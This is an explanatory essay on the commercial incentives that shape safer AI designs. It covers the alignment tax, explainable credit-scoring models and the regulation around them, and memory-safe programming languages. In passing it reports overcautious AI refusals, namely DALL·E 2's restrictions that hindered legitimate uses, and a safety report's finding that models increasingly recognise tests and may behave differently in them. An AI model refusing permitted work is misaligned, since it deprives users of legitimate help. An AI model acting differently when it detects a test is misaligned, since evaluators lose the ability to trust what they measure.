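# Commercial incentives and the spread of safer AI designs

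## What it means for a market to favour a safer design

Private companies build most widely used AI systems, and they choose between designs partly by cost and by what will sell. Those choices affect safety. A bank can score loan applicants with a model whose workings its staff can follow, or with one that nobody can understand. A software company can give an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) access to a whole computer, or confine it to a few files. Sometimes the safer choice also makes more money, and then it spreads without any law or appeal to conscience. When it costs more or puts customers off, few firms adopt it. Research on these incentives draws on economics, the history of other technologies and, since about 2019, writing by AI researchers about the "tax" that safety imposes.

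### Architecture and safety

Here, the architecture of an AI system means the structure of its neural network, the way its developers train it, and the software around it that limits what it can do. In computer science the word usually covers only the layout of the network's layers and connections. Two products can use the same network structure and still differ greatly in safety if only one developer trains the network to refuse dangerous requests, or runs it inside a program that cannot reach the customer's bank account.

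A system can be safer because it fails less often, because people can inspect it more easily and so catch faults before they do damage, or because it can do less harm when it fails. A design can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a model that staff can read line by line may make more mistakes than one they can't read, and an agent with few permissions may make mistakes as often as one with many, but with smaller consequences.

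Buyers do not value the three properties equally. Customers notice frequent failures and will pay to avoid them. Limits on what a system can do mostly guard against rare events, and can feel like an inconvenience in daily use. Ease of inspection is worth most to buyers who have to account for their decisions, such as lenders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, and that in mortgage assessments it is "literally a legal blocker", since the law requires those decisions to be explainable. Anthropic invests in methods for looking inside models, so Amodei has a stake in the claim, but any company whose model can explain its decisions could sell it for uses where the law rules out opaque models.

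### The order in which technologies arrive

The idea of steering technology towards safer forms predates the current AI industry. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it differential technological development (many writers now say "differential technology development"), which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and protective gear to be developed early, and biological weapons as late as possible.

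Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world contains many independent powers and no ban is fully effective. People can still influence the speed of development and perhaps the order in which technologies are developed.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, found this view too dismissive of bans. He argued that opposition to nuclear power plausibly stopped or delayed certain types of nuclear technology without outlawing them, by making them too expensive to develop. In his view, commercial potential depends on more than the technology itself, and public sentiment, among other things, can change it radically. This is his answer to the possible objection that the affected technologies had no large commercial potential. If he is right, whether a safer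 design is profitable depends partly on voters, courts and regulators.

The "alignment problem" normally means the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Nielsen restated it as the problem of getting a liberal society's values and institutions, crucially the market, to favour technologies that reduce risk. He thinks markets already do this in some fields, through what he calls a safety loop. For example, the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, had three crashes in its first year. The danger to customers was immediate and obvious. The Comet never really recovered, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft.

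His other example is more ambiguous. Refrigerator makers replaced ammonia, which is toxic, with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and Nielsen counts this as the market working well to reduce, though not eliminate, risk. But CFCs turned out to destroy the ozone layer. The switch removed a danger to the households that bought refrigerators but created one for everyone else, which had no effect on sales. Nielsen expects the loop to work badly wherever harm is slow, hard to measure, thinly spread, or borne by third parties.

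Nielsen also doubts that differential technology development is a well-defined category. A missile shield looks defensive, yet many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's would make a nuclear first strike more likely. Nielsen finds it much easier to classify existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, than to judge the long-run effects of new ones. Comparing two designs from about the same time that do the same job avoids much of this difficulty.

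Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, emphasises relative timing. A protective technology can modify a risky one (carbon capture on a power plant), defend against it, or substitute for it by arriving earlier or in its place. Many safer AI architectures are substitutes, and for substitutes the order of arrival matters a lot. According to Sandberg, the technology that comes first tends to attract investment, set the standard and shape the regulations, and once it has a critical mass of users, later rivals struggle to catch up. This can cause lock-in, where a design stays dominant because of its early lead even though a rival might have been better. A safer design that arrives second therefore has to make up for its rival's head start as well as its own costs.

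### The safety tax

AI researchers call those costs a safety tax, or alignment tax, meaning the extra expense or lost performance of a safer design compared with the less safe alternative. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site with much writing on AI alignment, warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because the tax may take the form of developers' time, extra computation or a weaker product as well as money. The entry describes two extremes. If there is no tax, a developer loses nothing by choosing the aligned system and has no reason to release any other. At the maximum tax, alignment removes all of the system's performance, so only an unaligned system is useful.

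Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which he credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano distinguished two responses, which are summarised in the entry on the term at the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or by making the existing kinds easier to align. Reducing the tax is mostly engineering work. In a comment on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), a post that accompanied the talk, the researcher Rohin Shah observed that part of AI policy work amounts to improving the ability to pay the tax.

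In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who was then leading safety work at OpenAI, divided the drawbacks of aligning a model into three kinds. A performance tax means that the aligned model does some task worse. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the weeks or months between having a raw model and having one fit to release.

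He proposed a measure of the performance tax that converts easily into money. If a safer model scores lower than the original on some task and needs T per cent more computation per answer to match the original score, the tax is T per cent.

One way to use the extra computation is to run the model several times and keep the best answer. If the safer model has to run twice on every task, 100 tasks take 200 runs instead of 100, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four runs on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, those ten tasks take 40 runs and the other 90 take one each, which makes 130 runs and a tax of 30%. Leike's post gives 40% for this case because it counts all 40 runs on the ten tasks as extra, although the original model would have run once on each of them. In general, running a model *n* times on a fraction *f* of tasks, and once on the rest, increases computation by *f* × (*n* − 1).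 A firm that spends $100m a year on running its model would pay an extra $100m in the first case and $30m in the second.

The measure works only where further attempts help. If a model refuses a legitimate request every time, no number of runs will recover the lost performance. Leike's example of a safeguard that reduces performance is of this type. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were adopted more widely. Leike noted that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

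Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Customers who use a model over the internet can easily switch suppliers, so a firm that charges 10% more than its rivals could lose many of them in the long run. Far larger taxes can be tolerable for a system that isn't sold, because it has no customers to lose. Leike imagined using AI systems to do alignment research. If that work would cost 1% of the budget for a new model before tax, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to 11%, which a developer might well accept.

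The tax can also be negative, meaning that the safer design is cheaper or more useful. Leike reported that alignment training sometimes raises a model's benchmark scores, and that for most uses it makes the model much more usable than a raw language model. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a September 2024 post, disputed LessWrong's description of "No Tax" as the best case and asked whether the tax could be negative.

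Some formal definitions of the tax count harm to performance but never a benefit. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which concerns reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in text before answering), compares a model's reasoning performance before and after safety training. The tax equals any drop in performance, and is zero if performance holds steady or rises. This definition works well for studying side effects but poorly for studying adoption.

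The evidence on how often making a model safer reduces its performance is mixed. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this loss, the "safety tax", to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues and cites later work in which safety training disrupted a model's reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that such studies measure different things under particular training and testing conditions. It concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable. Even if the loss is small today, it may not stay small. Leike expected current techniques to stop working at some point on more capable models.

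### Harms that do not reach the seller

A positive safety tax would matter less if firms always gained as much from safety as they spent on it. They do not always do so, for two standard reasons that call for different remedies.

The first is the externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software, the victims may never have been customers of the chatbot's maker. The customers may regret the damage, but they gain nothing themselves by paying more for a model that would have refused. Giving them better information does not help, because they are not the ones at risk.

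The second is hidden quality, where buyers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Suppose a product sells for $100, and a safer version costs $7 more to make but buyers would pay $110 for it. Each sale of the safer version would create an extra $3 of gain for buyer and seller to divide. But if the two versions look the same, buyers will offer the same price for both, and sellers will earn $7 less on each safer one. Sellers stop making it, even though their customers wanted it and would have covered the extra cost.

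This problem is severe for AI products because even experts struggle to tell which ones are safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that benchmarks vary widely in quality, that a model may have dangerous behaviours even when a team searching for them finds none, and that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. It adds that there is no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Customers therefore have to rely largely on what the seller tells them.

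An experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) gives some grounds for thinking that buyers would pay for a safer design if they could see the difference. Participants bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data. Theory predicted that those who used the service would bid less than those who did not. Instead they bid more, and on average more than the label was worth to them in economic terms, though the average bid across the whole sample was close to the theoretical optimum. The paper cautions that its label removed all uncertainty, which many real labels cannot do. The result is therefore best read as evidence of demand when buyers can be certain of quality.

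Large companies are better placed than individuals to investigate what they buy. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has found its focus on safety helpful in winning their business. That is Anthropic's own account, and "safety" can mean many different things. A corporate customer has good reason to pay for a model that does not embarrass it or mishandle its files, but much less reason to pay for protection against the bioweapons and runaway systems that Amodei warns about, since most of that harm would fall on other people.

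### A rule for adoption

A simple rule puts these pieces together. It is a simplification for comparing cases and comes from no published model. A firm adopts the safer design when

**extra revenue − extra cost + (firm's share × harm avoided) > 0**

Each term compares the safer design with the one the firm would otherwise use. Extra revenue is negative if customers dislike the safer product or if it reaches the market late, so this term includes the delays Leike describes and any uncorrected loss of performance. Extra cost includes the development costs he describes and any computation the firm buys to restore performance. Harm avoided is an expected value, so removing a 1% chance of a $5bn accident counts as $50m. The firm's share is the part of that harm the firm would itself have paid for, through court awards, fines, repairs or insurance premiums. If customers pay extra to avoid harm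 to themselves, that money is already included in revenue and should not be counted twice.

A safer design might cost a firm $10m more, bring in no extra revenue and prevent $50m of harm. Adopting it would leave society $40m better off, whoever would have paid for the harm. If the firm would have paid for only 10% of the harm, adoption would save it $5m, which is $5m less than the extra cost. It would therefore reject the design, and society would forgo the $40m. The firm would break even if its share were 20%.

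There are four ways to close that gap.

| Route | Change from the 10% case | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 0 − 10 + 5 = −$5m |
| Raise revenue | The safer design is also more useful, and customers pay $6m more | 6 − 10 + 5 = +$1m |
| Cut cost | The extra cost falls from $10m to $4m | 0 − 4 + 5 = +$1m |
| Make the firm bear more of the harm | Its share rises from 10% to 22% | 0 − 10 + 11 = +$1m |
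| Let buyers see the difference | Customers who are themselves at risk can now recognise the safer product, and pay $6m more | 6 − 10 + 5 = +$1m |

Technical researchers have the most direct control over the cost of a safer design. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is easy to add and does little harm to a model's general abilities. Its proposed method therefore adds synthetic data to the text a model already learns from, and needs no new algorithm or architecture. But a method that is easy to adopt can still go unused. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, holds that developing better tools does little by itself to get good practice adopted. Its contributors worry that some incidents will persist even though established techniques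 could prevent them. Under the rule, even a cost of $1m is too high for a firm that gains nothing from the safer design.

Raising revenue is the strongest route while it lasts. When the safer design earns more than it costs, the firm adopts it even if the firm bears none of the harm. But the firm has then chosen the design for its usefulness, so a more useful but less safe one can replace it. Suppose the firm in the table's second row could switch to a faster, less safe system that would bring in $8m more. Its result from staying with the safer design would drop from +$1m to −$7m, and it would switch, although the $50m of harm is as large as before.

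Competition makes such switches more likely, since a firm that holds back may lose customers to one that does not. Game theorists have formally modelled such races. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, cites this work but rejects the conclusion that competition always reduces safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Liability works by making the firm bear more of the loss, even when the victims had no part in the sale. Letting buyers see which design is safer helps only to the extent that the buyers are also the people the product might hurt.

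## Explainable models in consumer lending

A US lender that turns down an applicant has to tell them why. Most lenders use statistical models to help them decide, so they need models whose results they can explain. This gives them a motive to choose a design that people can inspect, even though borrowers rarely know or care what kind of model a bank uses. Lending is therefore a good place to test whether such designs spread on their merits or because of legal requirements.

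### The duty to give reasons

Two federal statutes require lenders to explain unfavourable credit decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in the 1970s, lenders must give an applicant the "principal reasons" for refusing credit, closing an account or taking certain other unfavourable steps. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender relying on a credit score must also disclose the key factors that lowered it. Lenders send this information in an adverse action notice. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide the nonprofit research organisation developed with four large banks, these notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons. They are also meant to help people spot mistakes in their credit files, such as a default on a student loan they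 never took out, and see what to improve before they next apply.

When a lender refuses credit, it needs to give only a short, accurate list of reasons, which it can write without anyone there understanding the whole model. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

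### How a scorecard yields reasons

The traditional lending model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. Lenders often rescale the weights into points to make a scorecard.

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 700 points. It subtracts 2 points for each percentage point of the card limit in use and 60 for each payment missed in the past year, and adds 5 for each year of credit history. Applicants need 620 points to pass. An applicant who uses 90% of her limit, has missed two payments and has four years of history scores 700 − 180 − 120 + 20 = 420.

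To find the reasons, the lender compares her with a reference group. Regulatory guidance suggests using either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark, and it allows similar methods. This example uses people who only just passed, with an average score of 630.

| Input | Applicant | Average for those who just passed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | 90% | 40% | 50 × 2 = 100 |
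| Payments missed in the past year | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 60 = 90 |
| Years of credit history | 4 | 8 | 4 × 5 = 20 |

The points lost add up to 210, the gap between 420 and 630. The notice would list her card use first, then her missed payments, then her short history, and anyone with the formula could check the ranking.

Regression models can also be hard to interpret. The entries in a credit file are correlated, since people who borrow too much also tend to fall behind on payments, and it can be unclear how much weight each input should get. Developers deal with this by keeping only a few inputs. FinRegLab observes that their documentation usually covers the chosen inputs well but the excluded ones poorly. Lenders and regulators are so used to regression that they may overlook these gaps.

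### Why thousands of trees are harder to explain

Many newer lending models consist of decision trees. A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have been bankrupt in the past five years, and each final branch gives a prediction. In a gradient-boosted ensemble, each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model sums the outputs of all the trees. XGBoost, a popular open-source program of this kind, can build thousands of trees for a single model.

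These ensembles often predict better than a regression because they find combinations that a developer would not have time to look for. For example, a late payment on a card the borrower rarely uses may signal much less risk than one on a card used every week. A late payment therefore no longer lowers the score by a fixed number of points, because its effect depends on the rest of the file. Many trees contribute to that effect, so a bank could print out every tree and still be unable to tell an applicant which four inputs mattered most.

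### Restricting the model

Developers can restrict what a model learns so that people can follow how it reaches a result. They call such models inherently interpretable.

The simplest restriction is on the depth of the trees. A tree with only one question uses only one input. If every tree in the ensemble is like this, even a thousand trees add up to a separate curve for each input, and a lender can read reasons from the curves much as it would from a scorecard. Trees with two levels of questions let pairs of inputs interact, and trees with six levels can combine up to six inputs at a time, which few people could follow.

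Another restriction is the monotonic constraint, which lets predicted risk move in only one direction as an input rises. This affects inputs such as the share of the card limit in use, for which default risk often follows a U shape. People who hardly use credit are somewhat riskier than moderate users, and people close to their limits are much riskier. The figures below are invented and assume equal numbers of people in the two lowest bands.

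| Share of card limit in use | Actual default rate | Prediction without the constraint | Prediction if risk may only rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 10–40% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 40–70% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 70–100% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Without the constraint, the model counts card use against applicants in the lowest band, for whom a notice reading "credit use too high" would be false. The constrained model cannot assign moderate users a lower risk than light users, so the most accurate estimate it can give both bands is their average of 5%. The notice is then true whenever card use counts against an applicant, but the model understates the risk of light users and overstates that of moderate users. A lender that approves anyone with an estimated risk below 5.5% would therefore approve light users it would have rejected using the unconstrained model.

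The constraint does no harm when the irregularity is only noise in the data, and it may even improve predictions. FinRegLab gives the example of an input whose higher values generally go with lower risk, except for one band near the top that the model treats as neutral. A lender that finds no good reason for the exception can smooth it out. If the relationship really is U-shaped, some developers keep that shape and write separate reasons for too little and too much credit. They then have to make sure each applicant receives the right one.

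### Explaining the model afterwards

The other response is post hoc explanation, which leaves the model as it is and uses a separate tool to work out which inputs drove each decision. Some lenders at first built a second, simpler model that imitated the complicated one, and used it to explain their decisions. FinRegLab reports that practitioners now widely regard this method as too inaccurate for adverse action notices.

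Lenders have increasingly turned to Shapley values, a game theory method designed to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among its participants. Lenders use the method to assign each model input a share of the difference between an applicant's predicted risk and that of a reference group.

Suppose the reference prediction is 5% and the applicant's is 25%. She differs from the reference group in only two ways, heavy card use and missed payments. Heavy card use alone would raise the prediction to 9%, and missed payments alone would raise it to 11%. The two together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, so the share that each deserves depends on which one the calculation adds first. The Shapley method averages over both orders:

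- Heavy card use adds 4 points if it comes first (5% to 9%) and 14 if it comes second (11% to 25%), an average of 9.
- Missed payments add 6 points if they come first (5% to 11%) and 16 if they come second (9% to 25%), an average of 11.

The shares add up to the full 20 points, and missed payments go at the top of the notice. Twenty inputs produce more than a million combinations to evaluate, and some lending models have hundreds of inputs, so most software approximates the shares. The software must also fill in a value for each input it leaves out, which can create impossible applicants, such as someone with no credit cards and a large card balance.

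The lender must also choose how to turn these numbers into a notice. In FinRegLab's worked example, the four largest contributions to a refusal all concern late payments on bank cards and store cards over the past 30 and 90 days. A notice listing these four inputs would in effect give the same reason four times. Because Shapley values can be added together, the lender can combine the four into one reason with a total of 0.7, which leaves room for high credit use (0.2), large unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1). But grouping inputs too broadly can hide what the model is doing.

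Lenders can test the reasons listed for refusing an applicant. For example, they can replace the applicant's late-payment records with those of a randomly chosen good applicant and run the model again. If late payments were a main reason for the refusal, the predicted risk should fall and late payments should move down the list.

According to FinRegLab, most lenders combine restrictions with post hoc tools, in proportions that vary widely. FinRegLab gives no percentages, and the banks that took part in its discussions (Citibank, Fifth Third, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony) are much larger than a typical lender. Restrictions can make predictions worse, which is the performance tax that Leike described. Post hoc tools don't change the predictions, but they require skilled staff, computing power and time for testing, which is closer to his development tax.

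### How well the explanation tools work

A post hoc tool is only useful if its explanations are true. Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested whether such explanations are true in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study with FinRegLab. They used credit-bureau records of more than 600,000 credit card applicants to build simple and complex models that predict default. They then picked 3,000 applicants to whom an XGBoost model gave more than a 10% chance of defaulting, and treated them as refused. They ran tools from five companies and four open-source tools, each of which listed four inputs as the main causes of each refusal.

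Nobody knows the true reasons a complex model refuses an applicant, so the researchers tested the stated reasons indirectly. In one test, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs and checked whether the model approved them. If it approved many, something other than those inputs must have caused the refusal. In another, they improved the four inputs and measured how far the predicted risk fell.

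| Method of choosing the four inputs | Look-alikes approved, complex models | Look-alikes approved, regression | Refusals reversed by improving the four inputs, complex models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, ranked by how far they raised the risk | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 27% | 2% |

LIME is an older tool that fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one applicant. It was moderately useful on the regression, but on complex models it was little better than choosing inputs at random. The best Shapley tools worked well on both kinds of model. Two of the Shapley tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, so they could list something that had counted in the applicant's favour. With these two, the complex models approved between 15% and 24% of look-alikes.

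Even accurate reasons did not give most applicants a way to get approved. When Blattner and Spiess improved the four inputs that the best tool named, the complex models still refused 85% of the applicants. Those models used 652 inputs, so any four had only a small effect on the decision.

The tools often gave different results from one another as well. On complex models, two of the better Shapley tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, compared with 2.4 on the regression. Two LIME tools shared only 0.3. Much of the difference among the better tools came from near-duplicate inputs, such as payments 30 and 60 days late, and their results overlapped more when the researchers grouped similar inputs. Still, two people with identical files, refused by identical models, could receive different reasons because their lenders had bought different software. The regulations allow this because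 they do not prescribe a method.

The study could not test the wording that applicants would see, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs. JPMorgan Chase, which has an interest in the results, was among the funders. But the results are not very favorable to the tools as a group. They show that a lender can meet its legal duty with a complex model if it chooses the right tool and sets it up properly. An applicant who receives a notice cannot tell whether the lender did so.

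### What an interpretable model costs in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should not need tools that explain a model's decisions after the fact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and the lender could use the explanation to make its decisions. She also rejected the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. She held that a carefully built simple model usually performs about as well as a complicated one when the data are meaningful and well organised, as they are in credit files.

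Rudin's main evidence from lending comes from a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO with Google and several universities. Entrants had to build an opaque model that predicted default on home-equity credit lines, and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a model that needed no separate explanation. It scored each aspect of a credit file with its own small model and then combined the scores. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and Joanna Radin put its accuracy within about one percentage point of the best opaque models. The team did not win the main prize, but FICO gave it a separate award.

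One contest cannot settle the matter, and this one's data set had about 10,000 applications and only 23 inputs, which left little for a complicated model to find. Blattner and Spiess used far more data and found a larger gap in accuracy. Their regression ranked a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter 82% of the time, compared with 87% for XGBoost.

However, the regression used only 44 inputs and XGBoost used all 652, so the gap may have more to do with the number of inputs than with opacity. A small neural network that used the same 44 inputs is harder to interpret than the regression, yet it scored lower, at 80%. (The researchers tuned both by trial and error, so a better network might have done better.)

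The models that four of the companies submitted support Rudin's view more directly. One company used just 20 inputs and a method designed for transparency, while another put monotonic constraints on 187 of its 192 inputs. The study does not identify which score belongs to which model, but the companies' six models all scored between 84.4% and 87.1%, and only one scored below 86.3%. So both restricted models scored within 2.7 percentage points of the best one, and at least one of them scored within 0.8.

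Zest AI, which sells lending software and took part in the study, argues the opposite. In the company description it gave the researchers, it says that models with hundreds of inputs and advanced machine learning assess risk more accurately and help lenders approve borrowers from under-represented groups. This is plausible, because a simple model may treat everyone with a short or unusual credit history alike, while a more flexible model can distinguish those who would repay reliably. If Zest is right, restricting the model prevents some creditworthy people from getting loans.

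Zest has an obvious interest in this argument, since a lender satisfied with 20 inputs needs its software less. Rudin argued more generally that a company can charge for a proprietary model that nobody else understands, but that customers can easily copy a simple formula. If so, the market may supply too few interpretable models even where they are just as accurate.

### Whether the law made the difference

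Banks' willingness to use opaque models for fraud detection suggests that they do not value explainability for its own sake. FinRegLab reports that US financial institutions began using machine learning for purposes such as fraud detection several decades ago, and that they have used neural networks extensively to detect fraud. They adopted machine learning more slowly in lending, and banks were especially slow, because of "a mix of regulatory and technical considerations". Lenders must give reasons when they deny credit, but a bank that blocks a suspicious card payment does not generally have to send the customer an adverse action notice.

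The comparison is only suggestive, because fraud detection differs from lending in other ways. Banks see enormous numbers of card payments, usually find out within weeks which ones were fraudulent, and can often undo a mistaken block with a phone call. A lender may wait two years to learn whether a loan was sound. Banks might have adopted opaque models for fraud detection first even if the law had treated the two alike.

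Banks and non-bank lenders must both give reasons when they deny credit, but banks also answer to supervisors who examine how they build and check their models. FinRegLab finds that non-bank lenders may be more likely to adopt models with thousands of inputs, while banks tend to prefer fewer. Because both groups must give reasons, that duty alone doesn't explain the difference, and supervision probably accounts for part of the banks' caution. Banks also give commercial reasons: a model with too many inputs may fit past data closely but fail on new applicants, and every input has to be maintained.

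Some banks avoid having to explain a complicated model by keeping a traditional model for the main decision and running the complicated one only on applicants the first model rejects, as a "second look". The second model can turn a refusal into an approval but never the reverse. Many lenders that do this take the reasons in their rejection notices from the traditional model alone. The arrangement limits the commercial benefit of the more accurate model, which cannot screen out bad risks that the older one approves and which lenders generally do not use to set interest rates. Another attraction is that a bank can try out a new model with little risk of complaints.

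The law required lenders to explain their decisions but let them choose the design of their models. Under the adoption rule in the previous section, a large lender has good reason to keep a complex model and pay for tools to explain it. If a complex model reduced annual losses on $10bn in card loans from 3% to 2.8%, the lender would save $20m a year, enough to pay for a sizeable team to run and test the tools. A small lender would save far less and might find a simple model cheaper overall. The need to give accurate reasons was a strong argument for a scorecard before lenders had post hoc explanation tools, but it is now an argument for either a restricted model or a good explanation tool.

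Explanations would have some commercial value even if the law did not require them. According to FinRegLab, some lenders track the reasons they give over time, because a sudden shift can reveal that the applicants have changed or that the model has begun to fail. Clearer notices also reduce complaints. These benefits might persuade many lenders to inspect their models in general, but they provide much less incentive to work out accurate reasons for every person refused.

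### Changes to the rules since 2025

US regulators have recently loosened several of the rules around this duty, though not the duty itself. On 17 April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, issued by the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. That guidance called for staff who had not built a model to challenge it, and for closer scrutiny of models that were complex or important to the bank. The replacement keeps many of the same principles but has less force. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced the change, the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30bn in assets.

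The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies described as new and changing quickly. They said they would ask for public comment on how banks use them. A tree ensemble that scores loan applicants is still covered, but a language model that read the applications would not be. This gap has had little effect on lending so far. FinRegLab reports that banks do not widely use generative models for these decisions because they doubt they could manage the risks. A lender that did use one would still have to give applicants reasons for its decisions, which could create some demand for language models built to be interpretable.

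The same bulletin withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. Blattner and Spiess cite that guidance as evidence that developers are expected to be able to defend every relationship in a lending model as intuitive. If supervision helped keep banks' models simple, these changes could affect model design more than any change to the notices. FinRegLab's account of bank practice describes habits formed under the old guidance, and it is too early to know how many will last.

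The CFPB also changed Regulation B, publishing a final rule on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule ends liability under the regulation for "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups.

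Lenders must still give applicants reasons for adverse credit decisions. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), a critical analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, lists adverse action notices among the parts of Regulation B that the CFPB's rule left untouched. It also describes a lawsuit asking a federal court to strike down the rule. The end of disparate impact liability under the regulation removes one federal incentive to look inside a lending model, since lenders used to search for inputs that disadvantaged protected groups. Some of that incentive remains because state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still make lenders liable for such effects.

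The CFPB has also withdrawn its advice on how the duty applies to algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms and reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of any method they used to explain such a model. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the regulation's sample reasons. The agency's official list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, shows that it withdrew both on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents it withdrew pending a review, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the decision is not necessarily final.

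The circulars only interpreted the law, so withdrawing them did not change the statutes, regulations or official commentary, as NCLC (2025) pointed out. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but the agency no longer directs them, through guidance, to check their explanation tools, some of which did little better than chance in the 2023 tests.

The European Union is moving slowly in the other direction. Its AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Makers of high-risk systems will have to document them, provide for human oversight and make them transparent enough for lenders to interpret the results. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring.

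## Memory-safe programming languages

Lenders choose explainable models partly because the law makes them give reasons, but programmers have moved to safer languages without a comparable legal duty. Memory-safe languages prevent a large class of mistakes in how programs use memory. Google has counted these mistakes for years in Android, its phone operating system, so the evidence on what the safer languages achieved is unusually good.

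### What a memory error is

A computer's memory is like a long row of numbered slots. A running program reserves slots when it needs them and releases them when it has finished. One common mistake is to go past the end of the reserved space. If the program reserved room for eight characters and the user types twelve, the last four overwrite whatever is in the next slots. Another common mistake is to use slots after releasing them, when another part of the program may have stored something else there. Either mistake can make the program crash or continue with corrupted data, and many such mistakes are also security vulnerabilities.

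The language C, which dates from the early 1970s, and its successor C++ permit both mistakes. Neither makes a program check every position against the size of the reserved space, because each check takes time. Both also let programmers decide when to release memory, as does the newer language Zig. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, in Zig. Sumner (2026) explained in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that his team had to ask where the program released each piece of memory and how to ensure that this happened only once.

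A careful programmer can answer those questions for a short program, but not reliably for millions of lines that thousands of people have edited. Dan Wallach, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, attributed roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and the Chrome browser to the resulting memory-safety errors. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, also listed twelve remedies the industry had already tried, from training developers to automated testing.

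### Java, Python and the cost of automatic memory

Python and Java, which both appeared in the 1990s, manage memory for the programmer. Programs in these languages check that each position in a list or array is valid before using it. A garbage collector finds data that the program can no longer reach and frees the memory. Programmers never release memory by hand, so they cannot release it too early.

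Security was part of Java's appeal, but both languages probably spread mainly because they made programmers more productive. Programmers finished sooner when they did not have to manage memory by hand, and the same Java program could run on many kinds of computer. For most business software, these advantages mattered far more than the lost speed.

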